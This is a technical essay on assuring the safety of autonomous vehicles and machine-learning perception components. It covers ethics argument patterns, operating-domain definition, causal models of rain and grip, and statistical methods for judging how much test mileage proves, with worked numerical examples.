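In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) try to bring that question into the assurance argument. Their pattern, PRAISE, is a reusable argument in GSN whose top claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable for a given purpose in a given context. "Ethically acceptable" means that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. This test, which comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, excludes unreasonable objections, such as an operator's veto of every arrangement except the one most profitable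 to itself.

A team using PRAISE fills in three tables listing the benefits, residual risks and constraints on personal autonomy for each affected group. Porter and colleagues imagine a robotaxi service that runs from a city's main railway station. The groups it affects include passengers, pedestrians, residents, human taxi drivers, the companies involved and their workers, and the city council. The risks include lost privacy and lost work as well as collisions.

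The team then compares the tables to find combinations it should not allow. No group should bear risk without any benefit, and a group that bears risk for a minimal benefit should receive compensation. No one who bears risk should have their autonomy unduly constrained. If the team can't remove such a combination by changing the system or its surroundings, Porter and colleagues provisionally assume that deployment would be unacceptable. The team also checks whether the service would entrench existing inequality, for instance by making low-income residents travel further to find affordable transport.

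In the last step, specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss what remains. They go back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles, and technical or legal facts, and adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it. Philosophers, following John Rawls, call this method reflective equilibrium. In the invented example, the pedestrians' representatives might insist that the cars drive more slowly around the station.

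PRAISE requires a team to write down who benefits and who bears the burdens, which an average cannot show. But it sets no threshold, because Porter and colleagues leave open what counts as an "undue" constraint and how much psychological harm or loss of privacy is tolerable. Their robotaxi service is also hypothetical. Luke Munn has criticised AI ethics principles as meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. Porter and colleagues reply that they define their terms, include trade-offs in the argument and expect regulators to draw increasingly on ethical frameworks. The first point is only half convincing while "undue" has no agreed meaning, and the last depends on regulators who have so far asked for a safety case, not an ethics case.

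### From acceptable risk to rules for driving

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for turning a definition of "sufficiently safe" into system behaviour. The method takes that definition as an input, and the guidance illustrates how hard it is to obtain one with a consultation by the UK's Law Commission. The Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. The new UN rules use the competent and careful driver as their standard.

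SACE splits the top claim in two: the system is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context, and it remains so if it leaves that context. The context includes an operational domain model, which for cars is usually called the ODD. Engineers may write the model in prose or formally, but in both cases its level of detail affects safety. If the model for an office robot lists "walls" but not what they are made of, the team may overlook that some sensors can't detect translucent ones.

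The team next looks for hazards in the system's decisions. For example, when a car approaches a roundabout, a cyclist may or may not be there, the car may or may not detect one, and it can enter or wait. Working through the combinations shows that the car can hit a cyclist it failed to detect or one it detected but didn't wait for. If it stops for a cyclist who isn't there, the car behind may run into it. The team records each hazardous scenario as a situation and a decision, such as "the car is approaching a roundabout, a cyclist is to its right, and it enters". The team leaves out what the car detected because that is only a possible cause, so one entry covers both the missed cyclist and the bad decision.

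The safe operating concept, which Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti call the operational safety concept, addresses these hazards through requirements on behaviour that an observer could see from outside. For example, the car must keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to react if that vehicle brakes suddenly. To calculate this distance for each speed, engineers must assume how hard both vehicles can brake and how much grip the road has, and the safety case must state and justify those assumptions. The concept may also include a reduced operating domain for when something has gone wrong. A shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might continue at low speed to a place where passengers can get out.

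As Principle 4 requires, the team also searches the design for hazardous failures that these requirements don't cover. A traditional technique is to apply a list of guide words to each component. For an object detector, "less" could mean reporting fewer objects than are present, and "other than" could mean reporting the wrong kind. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible" for autonomous systems. In one of their examples, a shuttle may drive too close to the footpath because its cameras work badly in strong, low sun. The team can respond by changing the design, restricting the operation or adding a requirement. If it changes the design, it has to repeat the analysis.

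The claim about leaving the domain needs its own requirements. A flash flood can put a car outside its domain without warning, and a farm robot approved for rain but not snow may not detect when sleet has become snow. Engineers can build in a margin for noisy and delayed measurements, for example by treating 12 km/h as the wind limit for a drone that is allowed to fly in winds of up to 15 km/h. They also need a strategy for minimising risk once the system is outside its domain. An underwater vehicle that has gone too deep can return to its domain by rising, but a car taken outside its domain by the weather may have no way to return until conditions improve.

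Handing control to a person is often a poor strategy. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost a kilometre in that time.

SACE covers work before deployment and applies to one autonomous system at a time. Habli, Preston and Sujan (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, analysed 22 demonstrator projects and argue for a broader view, because hazards can also come from interactions with people and services around the system. An autonomous ship, for instance, depends on docking and maintenance services. The examples in SACE are short illustrations, and fuller case studies are planned. The method gives teams good questions to ask, but the guidance contains no evidence that using it helps them find more hazards.

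### Down to the lane detector

The requirements so far apply to the whole vehicle, and a machine-learning developer can't train a model to "keep a safe distance". In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) noticed that safety cases for automated driving stated requirements for the system, that newer safety cases covered perception components, and that no argument connected the two. A team could show that its detector found 95% of pedestrians without showing that 95% was enough for the car to be safe. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues had also called for explicit, concrete safety requirements to drive the assurance of learned models.

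*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through such a chain for a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane. A camera and a learned model find the lane markings, and conventional software uses those markings to estimate the car's position and steer.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Stays within the safe driving area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
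| Perception | Is wrong about the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 camera frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Lane detector | Keeps within limits on missed markings, false markings and how long such errors last |
| Learned model | Has an accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |

Recall is the share of real markings that the model finds, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real. The other figures in the case study imply about 100 frames per second, so 143 frames last roughly 1.4 seconds.

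The chain lets a reader trace a number in the model's specification back to a hazard on the road, and see which steps rest on judgement rather than calculation. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors persisting from one frame to the next build up exponentially, and arrive at a maximum error rate of 0.027 per frame, or a minimum accuracy of 0.973. They then lower the required accuracy to 0.889 after considering other safeguards in the car and the results of offline validation. This permits about four times as many errors, but they don't calculate how much the safeguards contribute. They leave the full derivations to later work.

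One requirement also looks wrong as written. It limits the mean *squared* position error to 0.66 m, but squared errors are measured in square metres, and a limit of 0.66 m² would allow a typical error of about 0.81 m. Such a slip is easy to spot because the paper writes the chain down.

*Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents another way to divide up a requirement. It models collision severity to set limits on uncertainty about an object's state, and uses a Bayesian model for uncertainty about whether the object exists. It then divides the requirements among components using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a total among contributors.

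Any such method has trouble with systematic failures. As Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge, a particular input or a gap in the training data can make a model fail every time until somebody fixes it. They therefore want developers to eliminate these failures during development, and to repeat the safety process whenever validation reveals a reproducible one.

### When 94% is enough and 99% is not

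A simpler calculation, with invented figures, shows how much depends on whether errors persist. Suppose the acceptance criterion allows at most 10⁻⁸ collisions per kilometre from missed pedestrians, or one in 100 million kilometres. The car has a relevant encounter, in which it would hit somebody unless it reacted, 0.01 times per kilometre. The permitted probability of missing the pedestrian in an encounter is then:

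10⁻⁸ collisions per km ÷ 10⁻² encounters per km = 10⁻⁶ per encounter

Now suppose that the car gets five camera frames in which to notice the pedestrian, and that a single detection is enough to make it brake in time. Harm requires five misses in a row. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one frame and the misses are independent, like rolls of a die, then:

*p*⁵ ≤ 10⁻⁶, so *p* ≤ 10⁻¹·² ≈ 0.063

A detector that misses the pedestrian in 6% of frames, and so has a recall of 94%, would be good enough.

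But the frames are a fraction of a second apart and show the same person in the same coat against the same background, so whatever caused the first miss will often cause the next four. If the misses are fully correlated, the detector sees the pedestrian in all five frames or in none, and the extra frames don't help. The permitted miss rate per frame is then 10⁻⁶, about 60,000 times stricter than if the misses were independent.

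The earlier detector missed one pedestrian in 20 in low sun, and its overall recall was about 98.9% on the route with 20% low sun. With the same recall, its failure rate per encounter depends on how its misses are correlated between frames. If they are independent from frame to frame within each kind of light, it fails to see the pedestrian in about 6 encounters in 100 million, well within the limit. If they are fully correlated, it fails in about 1.1% of encounters, more than 10,000 times the limit.

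Real detectors will mostly lie somewhere in between, and recall can't show where. Recall also gives equal weight to a pedestrian on the pavement and one in the car's path, although missing the second is far more dangerous. The claim should therefore set an upper limit on the probability that the detector misses a person throughout a relevant encounter, and state the conditions and the expected number of encounters. Testers need recordings of whole encounters to check this claim, including plenty in low sun, because unrelated photographs can't show whether misses occur in consecutive frames.

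## Describing the conditions in which the system operates

Every requirement and test in a safety case depends on a description of the system's surroundings, even if nobody has written it down. The pedestrian detector, for example, has a requirement about low sun only because somebody thought of that condition. In Burton and Herd's contract, this description supplies the assumptions *A*. Without a written description, a team can't tell whether the 10,000 tests its detector passed covered the conditions that matter.

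Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without a defined operating envelope, general-purpose AI models have too many applications, and so too many risks, for anyone to assess. Most audits examine a model's general properties and ignore where people will use it. The SACE guidance from the University of York has teams define and validate a domain model before they define operating scenarios.

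### Lists, formats and combinations

The simplest model is a list in ordinary prose, such as "urban roads, daylight, light rain, up to 50 km/h". Engineers write it from experience and anyone can read it. A reviewer can check whether it mentions snow, but two reviewers may disagree about whether a particular shower is light rain, and no program can determine which of them is right.

Structured descriptions remove much of this vagueness. ISO 34503, the international standard for specifying the ODD of an automated vehicle, sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. OpenODD, from the industry body ASAM, is a format that both people and software can read, and its entries have units and limits. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) follows OpenODD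 in describing a car that parks itself. In its table, rain is heavy from 0.77 cm per hour, and the thickest class of fog means visibility below 60 metres. With these limits, a program can check whether the car is inside its domain, or whether the test set contains at least one recording in each class of fog.

Setting limits on each condition separately does little to define which combinations are allowed. A domain that allows 20 mm of rain per hour and temperatures down to −5 °C also allows freezing rain, unless somebody excludes it. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) note in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that the range of a single parameter is often obvious, but the connections between parameters can be almost impossible to define in advance when they depend on something as complex as the weather.

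In SOCA, a method that Butz and colleagues at Bosch published in 2020, engineers divide the road layout into zones, list the relevant features of a situation with their possible values, and decide how the car should behave in each combination. At a crossing, for example, there might be no pedestrian, one approaching or one on the road; the light might be green, red or broken; and the road beyond might be free or blocked. That gives 18 combinations. In one of them, the light is green and there is no pedestrian, but the road beyond is blocked. The car must then wait before the crossing so that it doesn't stop on it, a requirement that people easily forget.

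With SOCA, a team can show that it has specified a behaviour for every combination of the features it chose, but not how often a combination occurs, what causes it, or whether the features were the right ones. The work also grows quickly, since ten features with three values each produce 59,049 combinations.

### Seeing a condition and setting it

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. If the arrows run from causes to effects, the diagram is a causal Bayesian network, which engineers can also use to work out what would happen if they changed one of the variables.

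*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with illustrative numbers. A camera-based detector misses 5.5% of objects overall, but only about 4.8% of brightly lit ones, a figure implied by the paper's tables. The difference is due to the weather, which affects both the light and the detector. The sun shines 60% of the time overall and about 82% of the time when objects are brightly lit. An engineer who mistakenly attributed the difference to brightness might add a step that brightens dark images.

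Causal analysis separates these effects by distinguishing two probabilities:

P(miss | light = high) ≈ 4.8%

P(miss | do(light = high)) ≈ 5.85%

The first describes the cases in which the light happened to be strong. The "do" in the second means that somebody sets the light to high in all weathers without changing the weather. Strong light by itself makes this detector slightly worse. Gansch and colleagues calculate that the brightening step would raise the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while moving images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%. These differences are small and do not come from a real camera, but the first engineer would have used accurate data to justify a change that made the car worse.

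They also compare a causal network with a fault tree, using a made-up perception system with two sensors. The fault tree assumes that its basic events are independent, whereas in the network dense traffic both hides objects from one sensor and degrades the other. A simple comparison of situations with and without hidden objects suggests that the miss rate would fall by a factor of 2.5 if nothing were ever hidden. The causal calculation gives a factor of about 2, because some of the apparent benefit comes from lighter traffic. In the fault tree, removing dense traffic would eliminate every miss, but in the network it divides the miss rate by 3.6, because the sensors sometimes fail for other reasons.

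### An example with rain

A structural causal model replaces the probability tables with equations. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, take their definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A model *M* consists of a set of functions and a probability distribution over background factors:

*M* = ({*f*ᵢ}, *P*ᵤ), where *V*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*pa*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ)

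Each variable *V*ᵢ depends on its direct causes in the model, *pa*ᵢ, and on a background factor *u*ᵢ that stands for everything the model leaves out. The background factors must be independent of one another, and the arrows must not form a loop. The operation do(*X* = *x*) replaces the equation for *X* with *X* = *x* and leaves the other equations unchanged.

Suppose, as an invented example, that rain affects both the grip of the road and the view of the camera:

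rain = *u*₁

grip = *f*(rain, *u*₂)

view = *g*(rain, *u*₃)

failure to stop = *h*(grip, view, *u*₄)

It rains during 20% of the car's encounters with pedestrians. The road is slippery in 80% of the rainy encounters and 10% of the dry ones. The camera's view is poor in half of the rainy encounters and in none of the dry ones. For every 100,000 encounters, the car fails to stop this many times:

| | Clear view | Poor view |
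|---|---|---|
| Good grip | 1 | 20 |
| Slippery road | 3 | 40 |

The car's records would show 19.3 failures per 100,000 encounters in rain and 1.2 in dry weather. They would also show 15.3 failures on slippery roads and 1.5 on roads with good grip, so slippery roads look ten times as dangerous. But two-thirds of the slippery encounters happen in rain, when the view is often poor as well. To find the effect of grip alone, an engineer fixes the grip and leaves the rain and the view as they are. The view is then poor in 10% of encounters, whatever the grip:

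P(failure | do(slippery)) = 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.7 per 100,000

P(failure | do(good grip)) = 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 per 100,000

Slipperiness therefore multiplies the failures by about 2.3. Across all weathers, the car fails 4.8 times per 100,000 encounters. Perfect tyres would reduce this to 2.9, not to the 1.5 that one might infer from the records. In rain, perfect grip would reduce the failures from 19.3 to 10.5, while a perfectly clear camera would reduce them to 2.6, so the team should probably buy a lens washer before it buys tyres.

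Engineers can also use the same model to plan tests. They often wet a test track with sprinklers, but under a clear sky this makes the road slippery without obscuring the camera's view. The car would fail 3 times per 100,000 encounters on such a track and 19.3 times in real rain, so the plan must include tests that combine a slippery road with poor visibility.

It can also provide a requirement for a component. If the acceptance criterion allows 5 failures per 100,000 encounters in rain, and the roads stay as slippery as before, the view may be poor in at most 7% of rainy encounters. The people who design the lens washer can test it against that figure without knowing anything about pedestrians. A runtime monitor should measure image quality and grip, because a rain sensor can't distinguish the 3-failure situation from the 40-failure one. The monitor's inputs will sometimes be uncertain.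 *CUBICS* (2026), which presents a way to estimate the performance of learned components in different situations, points out that a system may be unable to determine with certainty whether it is in rain or darkness.

An investigator can also use the equations to analyse a single event. After a collision, they can work out which background factors are consistent with it, keep those fixed, change the grip and calculate whether the car would have stopped. Probability tables alone generally can't determine this, because they describe how often things happen rather than how a particular encounter would have gone.

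### Adding the rules to the model

Engineers can calculate failure rates from these equations, but the equations don't specify which situations are acceptable. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes models that combine causal links and probabilities with explicit constraints that a machine can verify. These models describe conditions in the environment, the context and the system itself. In the rain example, a constraint might limit the car to 20 km/h when the road is slippery and visibility is poor. Engineers could trace this constraint back to the hazard it controls, and tighten it for a route with more pedestrians.

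Zou and colleagues intend the models to support hazard analysis, the derivation of requirements, the verification of probabilistic guarantees, and monitoring during operation. Using a single model for these tasks would help, because if a simulator and a monitor define "poor visibility" differently, the safety case can be wrong even when each is correct. They illustrate hazard analysis and the derivation of requirements with driving examples, which make the proposal concrete, but a comparison with other methods would be needed to show whether engineers overlook fewer hazards.

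Despite the similar name, this hand-built model differs from the "world models" of machine learning, which are networks that learn to predict what will happen next. Some of these networks produce impressively realistic street scenes, but Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives a reason to still build a model by hand. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, whereas assurance often requires knowing how worsening visibility itself changes safety. Learned models also tend to leave out the operating assumptions and limits.

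Giving the network the car's planned action as an input doesn't solve this. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, observe that driving records contain only the outcomes of actions somebody took. If drivers in the records always waited at a blind corner, the records can't show how pedestrians would have reacted to a car that didn't wait. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also warns that a network's internal state may be good enough for predicting rewards but leave out information that a safety constraint needs, such as which space is occupied.

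### Finding the boundary by analysis and from data

Koopmann and colleagues show how analysts could use causal analysis to set a limit on operation. Their main case is low friction between the tyres and the road, defined as a coefficient of 0.4 or less. They measure the danger by comparing the braking and steering needed in a situation with what the car can deliver. The analyst draws a model of the causes and effects of low friction, then checks whether those causes explain the low friction in the data and how much low friction increases the danger. If the effect is large, the analyst looks for causes that the developers can control or avoid.

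In their sketch, this leads to a rule that the car shall not operate when at least 10 mm of rain per hour is falling and the temperature is 0 °C or lower. The team would then use the model to test whether the rule makes low friction rarer or less harmful. Koopmann and colleagues contrast this rule with a general one such as "always keep 5 metres away from others", which also lowers the average danger but doesn't help a car that swerves on an icy road with nobody near it, and makes the car keep a needless distance from parked vehicles. Their own rule is only an example, and it would let the car drive in freezing drizzle or over last night's frozen puddles, but readers can see these gaps because the rule has a stated cause.

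Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, start from recorded data. A simple way to turn this data into a domain is to draw the tightest convex shape around it. If a car has driven at 10 °C in 20 mm of rain per hour, and at −20 °C in dry weather, the shape also includes freezing rain at −5 °C and 10 mm per hour, which the car has never driven in.

Their method instead places a bell-shaped function around each record. Its value α*ᵢ*(*x*) is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 as conditions become less similar. They combine all the functions into one score:

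α(*x*) = 1 − ∏ (1 − α*ᵢ*(*x*))

If two records give a condition values of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give it 0, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, developers hold back some of the accepted records and decide what share of them the domain may wrongly exclude. Some records show conditions known to lie outside the domain. If one of these conditions scores too high, the procedure shrinks the function that contributes most to the score, and repeats this until none of them scores too high. Christensen and colleagues validated the method on synthetic benchmarks and a real aviation case, and proved that the volume of the domain converges under stated assumptions. The same data produce the same domain regardless of the order in which they arrive, which is useful in certification.

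The domain shows where suitable data exist, but not where the system is safe. Someone has to decide beforehand which records to include. How often a condition is recorded doesn't affect the domain's shape, so a single record can extend the boundary as far as a thousand repeated ones. The developers keep the counts as separate evidence of coverage.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance combine the two approaches for their self-parking car. They list the abilities the car needs, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions each ability depends on. They then use a hazard analysis and a fault tree to turn "danger of collision with pedestrians" into measurable conditions, including rain, fog, light and speed. A Bayesian network uses these conditions to estimate, during operation, how well the detector is likely to perform and how uncertain that estimate is.

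They also refine the limits with a decision tree, a learning procedure that produces if-then rules, here from simulated drives. Some of the rules look wrong. Two of them can place a car doing 60 km/h in 1 cm of rain per hour both inside and outside its domain. Under others, in certain light, at more than 56.64 km/h and in very heavy rain, the car is inside its domain if the fog value is 2,615 or less, and outside if it is higher. Their table measures fog as visibility in metres, so these rules would allow the car to drive in thicker fog but not in thinner fog. The simulator's fog value may mean something else, or the foggy runs may have happened to have fewer pedestrians in the way. In either case, thicker fog doesn't make a camera see better, so an engineer with a causal model would have a reason to question the rules before using them.

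### The hazard that is missing from the model

All of these methods work with the conditions that somebody chose to include. A team can calibrate its probabilities, improving them until they match the observed frequencies, but Ma and colleagues argue that better calibration can't recover a hazard that the model doesn't represent.

In the rain example, the car failed 3 times per 100,000 encounters on slippery roads with a clear view. Suppose this figure is an average of two situations. In 1% of the encounters, low sun reflects off the wet road into the camera and the car fails 200 times per 100,000; in the other 99%, it fails once per 100,000. The model has no variable for the position of the sun, so it predicts the average of 3, which matches what the team observes, and more data of the same kind will only confirm it. The company then opens an evening service on a road that runs west, where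 half of these encounters have the reflection. The car now fails about 100 times per 100,000 encounters, an increase the team could not have predicted from the model.

This objection is correct, I think, in the sense that no calculation inside the model can answer it; but some omissions do leave traces.

In the rain example, rain is supposed to be the only reason why slippery roads and poor views occur together. If they still coincide more often than by chance among rainy encounters, the model is missing a common cause. This is probably the intensity of the rain, because heavy rain worsens both and the model only records whether it is raining. Koopmann and colleagues use independence between effects, once their known common causes are held fixed, as a sign of whether a model includes all the relevant direct causes. They similarly check whether the known causes explain the low friction in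 the data. If many roads are slippery without rain or frost, analysts should look for other causes, such as wet leaves or spilled diesel.

Neither check would reveal the reflected sun, which nobody recorded and which affects only the failures. The team might notice it later if the failures cluster in the evening. Ma and colleagues therefore want safety conclusions to depend on stated assumptions, and want the system to check during operation whether those assumptions still hold. A prose list can omit the reflection just as easily, and it makes no predictions that could turn out wrong. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to avoid relying on any one model than to prefer the simpler kinds.

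The effort of building the models is a more practical difficulty. If a detector depends directly on ten conditions with three levels each, its probability table needs 59,049 rows, one for each combination, and many combinations will be too rare to measure. Engineers can reduce the number of rows by merging levels or adding intermediate variables, such as "view", but they must justify the assumption behind each simplification. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the arrows and to estimate the probabilities from data, because people judge probabilities badly. They have not yet validated their approach on data from a real system.

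AI could do some of this work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large general-purpose models to translate requirements, counterexamples and verification results into draft monitoring rules and safety constraints. Before any draft became part of the safety architecture, engineers would check each rule against the property it came from and validate each constraint by formal analysis, so the safety case would not have to rely on the AI that wrote the drafts. Ma and colleagues suggest dividing the work in a similar way for hazards. A language model might propose that a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, but the probability has to come from observation or calibrated predictions.

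Checking drafts in this way catches wrong rules more reliably than missing ones, because a missing rule has no source property to compare it with. Wrong arrows in a causal diagram are likewise easier to catch than missing ones. Koopmann and colleagues point out that a missing arrow rules out a direct influence, whereas an arrow only allows for one. A reviewer of an AI-drafted diagram should therefore spend at least as much time on the pairs of variables without an arrow as on those with one, and ask what evidence the team has that one variable doesn't directly affect the other.

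## What test mileage and crash records can prove

A model of the operating conditions helps engineers decide which tests to run, but they also need to know how many. The most direct way to support a claim about rare failures is to drive for a long time and count the failures. If there are none, a simple rule gives the distance needed to support the claim.

### The failure-free rule

Suppose a car has a probability *p* of a collision in each kilometre. The chance that it drives *n* kilometres without one is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To claim with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below *p*, testers need a distance so long that a car with exactly that rate would complete it without a collision at most 5% of the time:

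(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti use the example of one collision per 3.85 million km. The rule gives about 11.5 million km of driving without a collision, and they give 11.6. If the plan allows for one collision, the condition becomes:

e^(−*np*) × (1 + *np*) ≤ 0.05, so *np* ≥ 4.74

The car then needs about 18 million km, and allowing a second collision raises this to about 24 million. Testers should decide in advance how many collisions to allow, because if they extend the test each time the car fails, a car at the limit has more than a 5% chance of eventually passing.

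The 95% means that a car exactly at the permitted collision rate would rarely pass the test. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% probability of being safe enough. Cars that are safe enough can also fail. A car with half the permitted collision rate has only a 22% chance of driving 11.5 million km without a collision, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate still fails about a quarter of the time.

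For rarer failures, the amount of driving required becomes impractical. Showing that a system meets the lane-keeping case study's limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour requires 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34 years for 1,000 cars driving day and night. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, take it as established that road testing alone requires an infeasible distance. In what the car industry calls the "approval trap", a company builds a car and then finds that measuring its failure rate on the road requires a huge fleet and many years.

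### What the rule takes for granted

The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same, so the software can't change during the test. An update after 8 million km may remove one cause of collisions and introduce another. Unless the team can argue that the update did no harm, only the distance driven since then counts.

The test driving must also represent later use. For example, more kilometres at noon would not reveal how often a detector misses pedestrians in low sun.

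The rule also assumes that collisions are independent events. Cars that run the same software can fail for the same reason, such as the same badly marked roadworks. If each such cause leads to five collisions on average, there are a fifth as many causes as collisions, and the fleet needs about 58 million km without a collision instead of 11.5 million. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents a model that lets an assessor express doubt about independence. The model has a separate probability that the software fails again immediately after a failure, and the assessor states how confident they are that consecutive results depend on each other.

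Even counting the failures can be difficult. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and their answer depends on how they model other road users' reactions.

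In one of Salako and Muhammad's invented logs, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A less detailed log would show only four failures. They prove bounds on the confidence that each kind of log can support, and find that even conservative use of the less detailed kind can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A team should therefore decide what to record before the test starts, because the missing details may be impossible to recover afterwards.

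### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than collisions, so learning from them can reduce the test distance needed. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating the probability of events more extreme than any on record. Hydrologists use it with a few decades of measurements to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-year flood.

For a car, engineers might record the shortest time to collision in each encounter, meaning the time left before impact if neither party changes course. They choose a threshold, such as 1 second, and measure how far each near miss falls below it. Under fairly general conditions, these amounts *y* approximately follow a known family of curves once the threshold is strict enough:

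P(a near miss goes beyond *y*) = (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Engineers estimate the scale *σ* and the shape *ξ* from the data. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*). A collision is a near miss that uses up the full second, so engineers set *y* to 1 and multiply the result by the number of near misses per kilometre.

Suppose a fleet has 200 near misses in a million kilometres and *σ* is 0.1 seconds. If *ξ* is 0, the formula predicts one collision in about 110 million km. If *ξ* is 0.1, it predicts one in about 5 million km, and if *ξ* is −0.1, it predicts that collisions never happen. With 200 near misses, the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.07, so the data could hardly rule out any of these three predictions. The team would need data on many more near misses, but could collect it far sooner than data on collisions.

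The added assumption is that collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This is plausible for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, but a car that fails to detect a person lying on the road may have no relevant near misses, because its ordinary late braking doesn't resemble that failure.

### Starting from prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a car before it first drives on public roads. Bayesian inference combines this prior knowledge with test results, but the answer can depend heavily on how an assessor turns that knowledge into probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements from the assessor and then uses the worst case consistent with them.

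In a simple version, the assessor has confidence *θ* that the collision rate is no higher than a strict engineering goal *ε*. The remaining probability, 1 − *θ*, could lie anywhere above *ε*. The worst case is that it lies just above the limit *p*, where a bad car is most likely to get through the test by luck. After *n* kilometres without a collision, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least:

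*θ* e^(−*εn*) ÷ [*θ* e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*) e^(−*pn*)]

Suppose the limit is again one collision per 3.85 million km and the engineering goal is ten times stricter. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the goal has been met needs only 3.2 million km of driving to reach 95% confidence in the limit. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs 12.6 million km, slightly more than the failure-free rule requires. Prior evidence therefore reduces the required driving only if it is strong.

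A collision during the test can undo much of the benefit of prior confidence that the car is extremely safe, because it is evidence that the car may not be. In the worst case, the prior confidence no longer helps at all. To avoid this, the assessor also has to state how low the collision rate could realistically be.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds that limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims. It also notes that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, so operating evidence matters more. But an assessor would normally get a high *θ* from those same established methods. Zhao and colleagues likewise expect substantial advantages only where the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing.

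The argument therefore also assumes that someone has good grounds for the 90%. That figure is a judgement, whether the assessor writes it as one probability or uses subjective logic, which represents uncertainty separately. If it rests on simulations, and both the simulations and the road tests leave out low sun, the two sources will agree because they share that omission.

### Testing redundant parts separately

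BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that supported its development and approval. The team identifies hazardous scenarios, designs a system with redundant parts, and measures the uncertainties in each part and in the environment. It then combines these uncertainties in a simulation with many random variations to estimate the residual risk, and finds out which ones affect the result most.

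The saving comes from testing the parts separately. In their example, a camera, a lidar and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. If every failure probability was equally plausible beforehand, *k* misses in *n* encounters give an estimate of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which works out at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The system fails when at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian:

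*P* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

A team that tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the design reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100. The estimate is an average over the remaining uncertainty, not an upper limit. To show with 95% confidence that the complete system fails this rarely, the failure-free rule would require about 270,000 stops.

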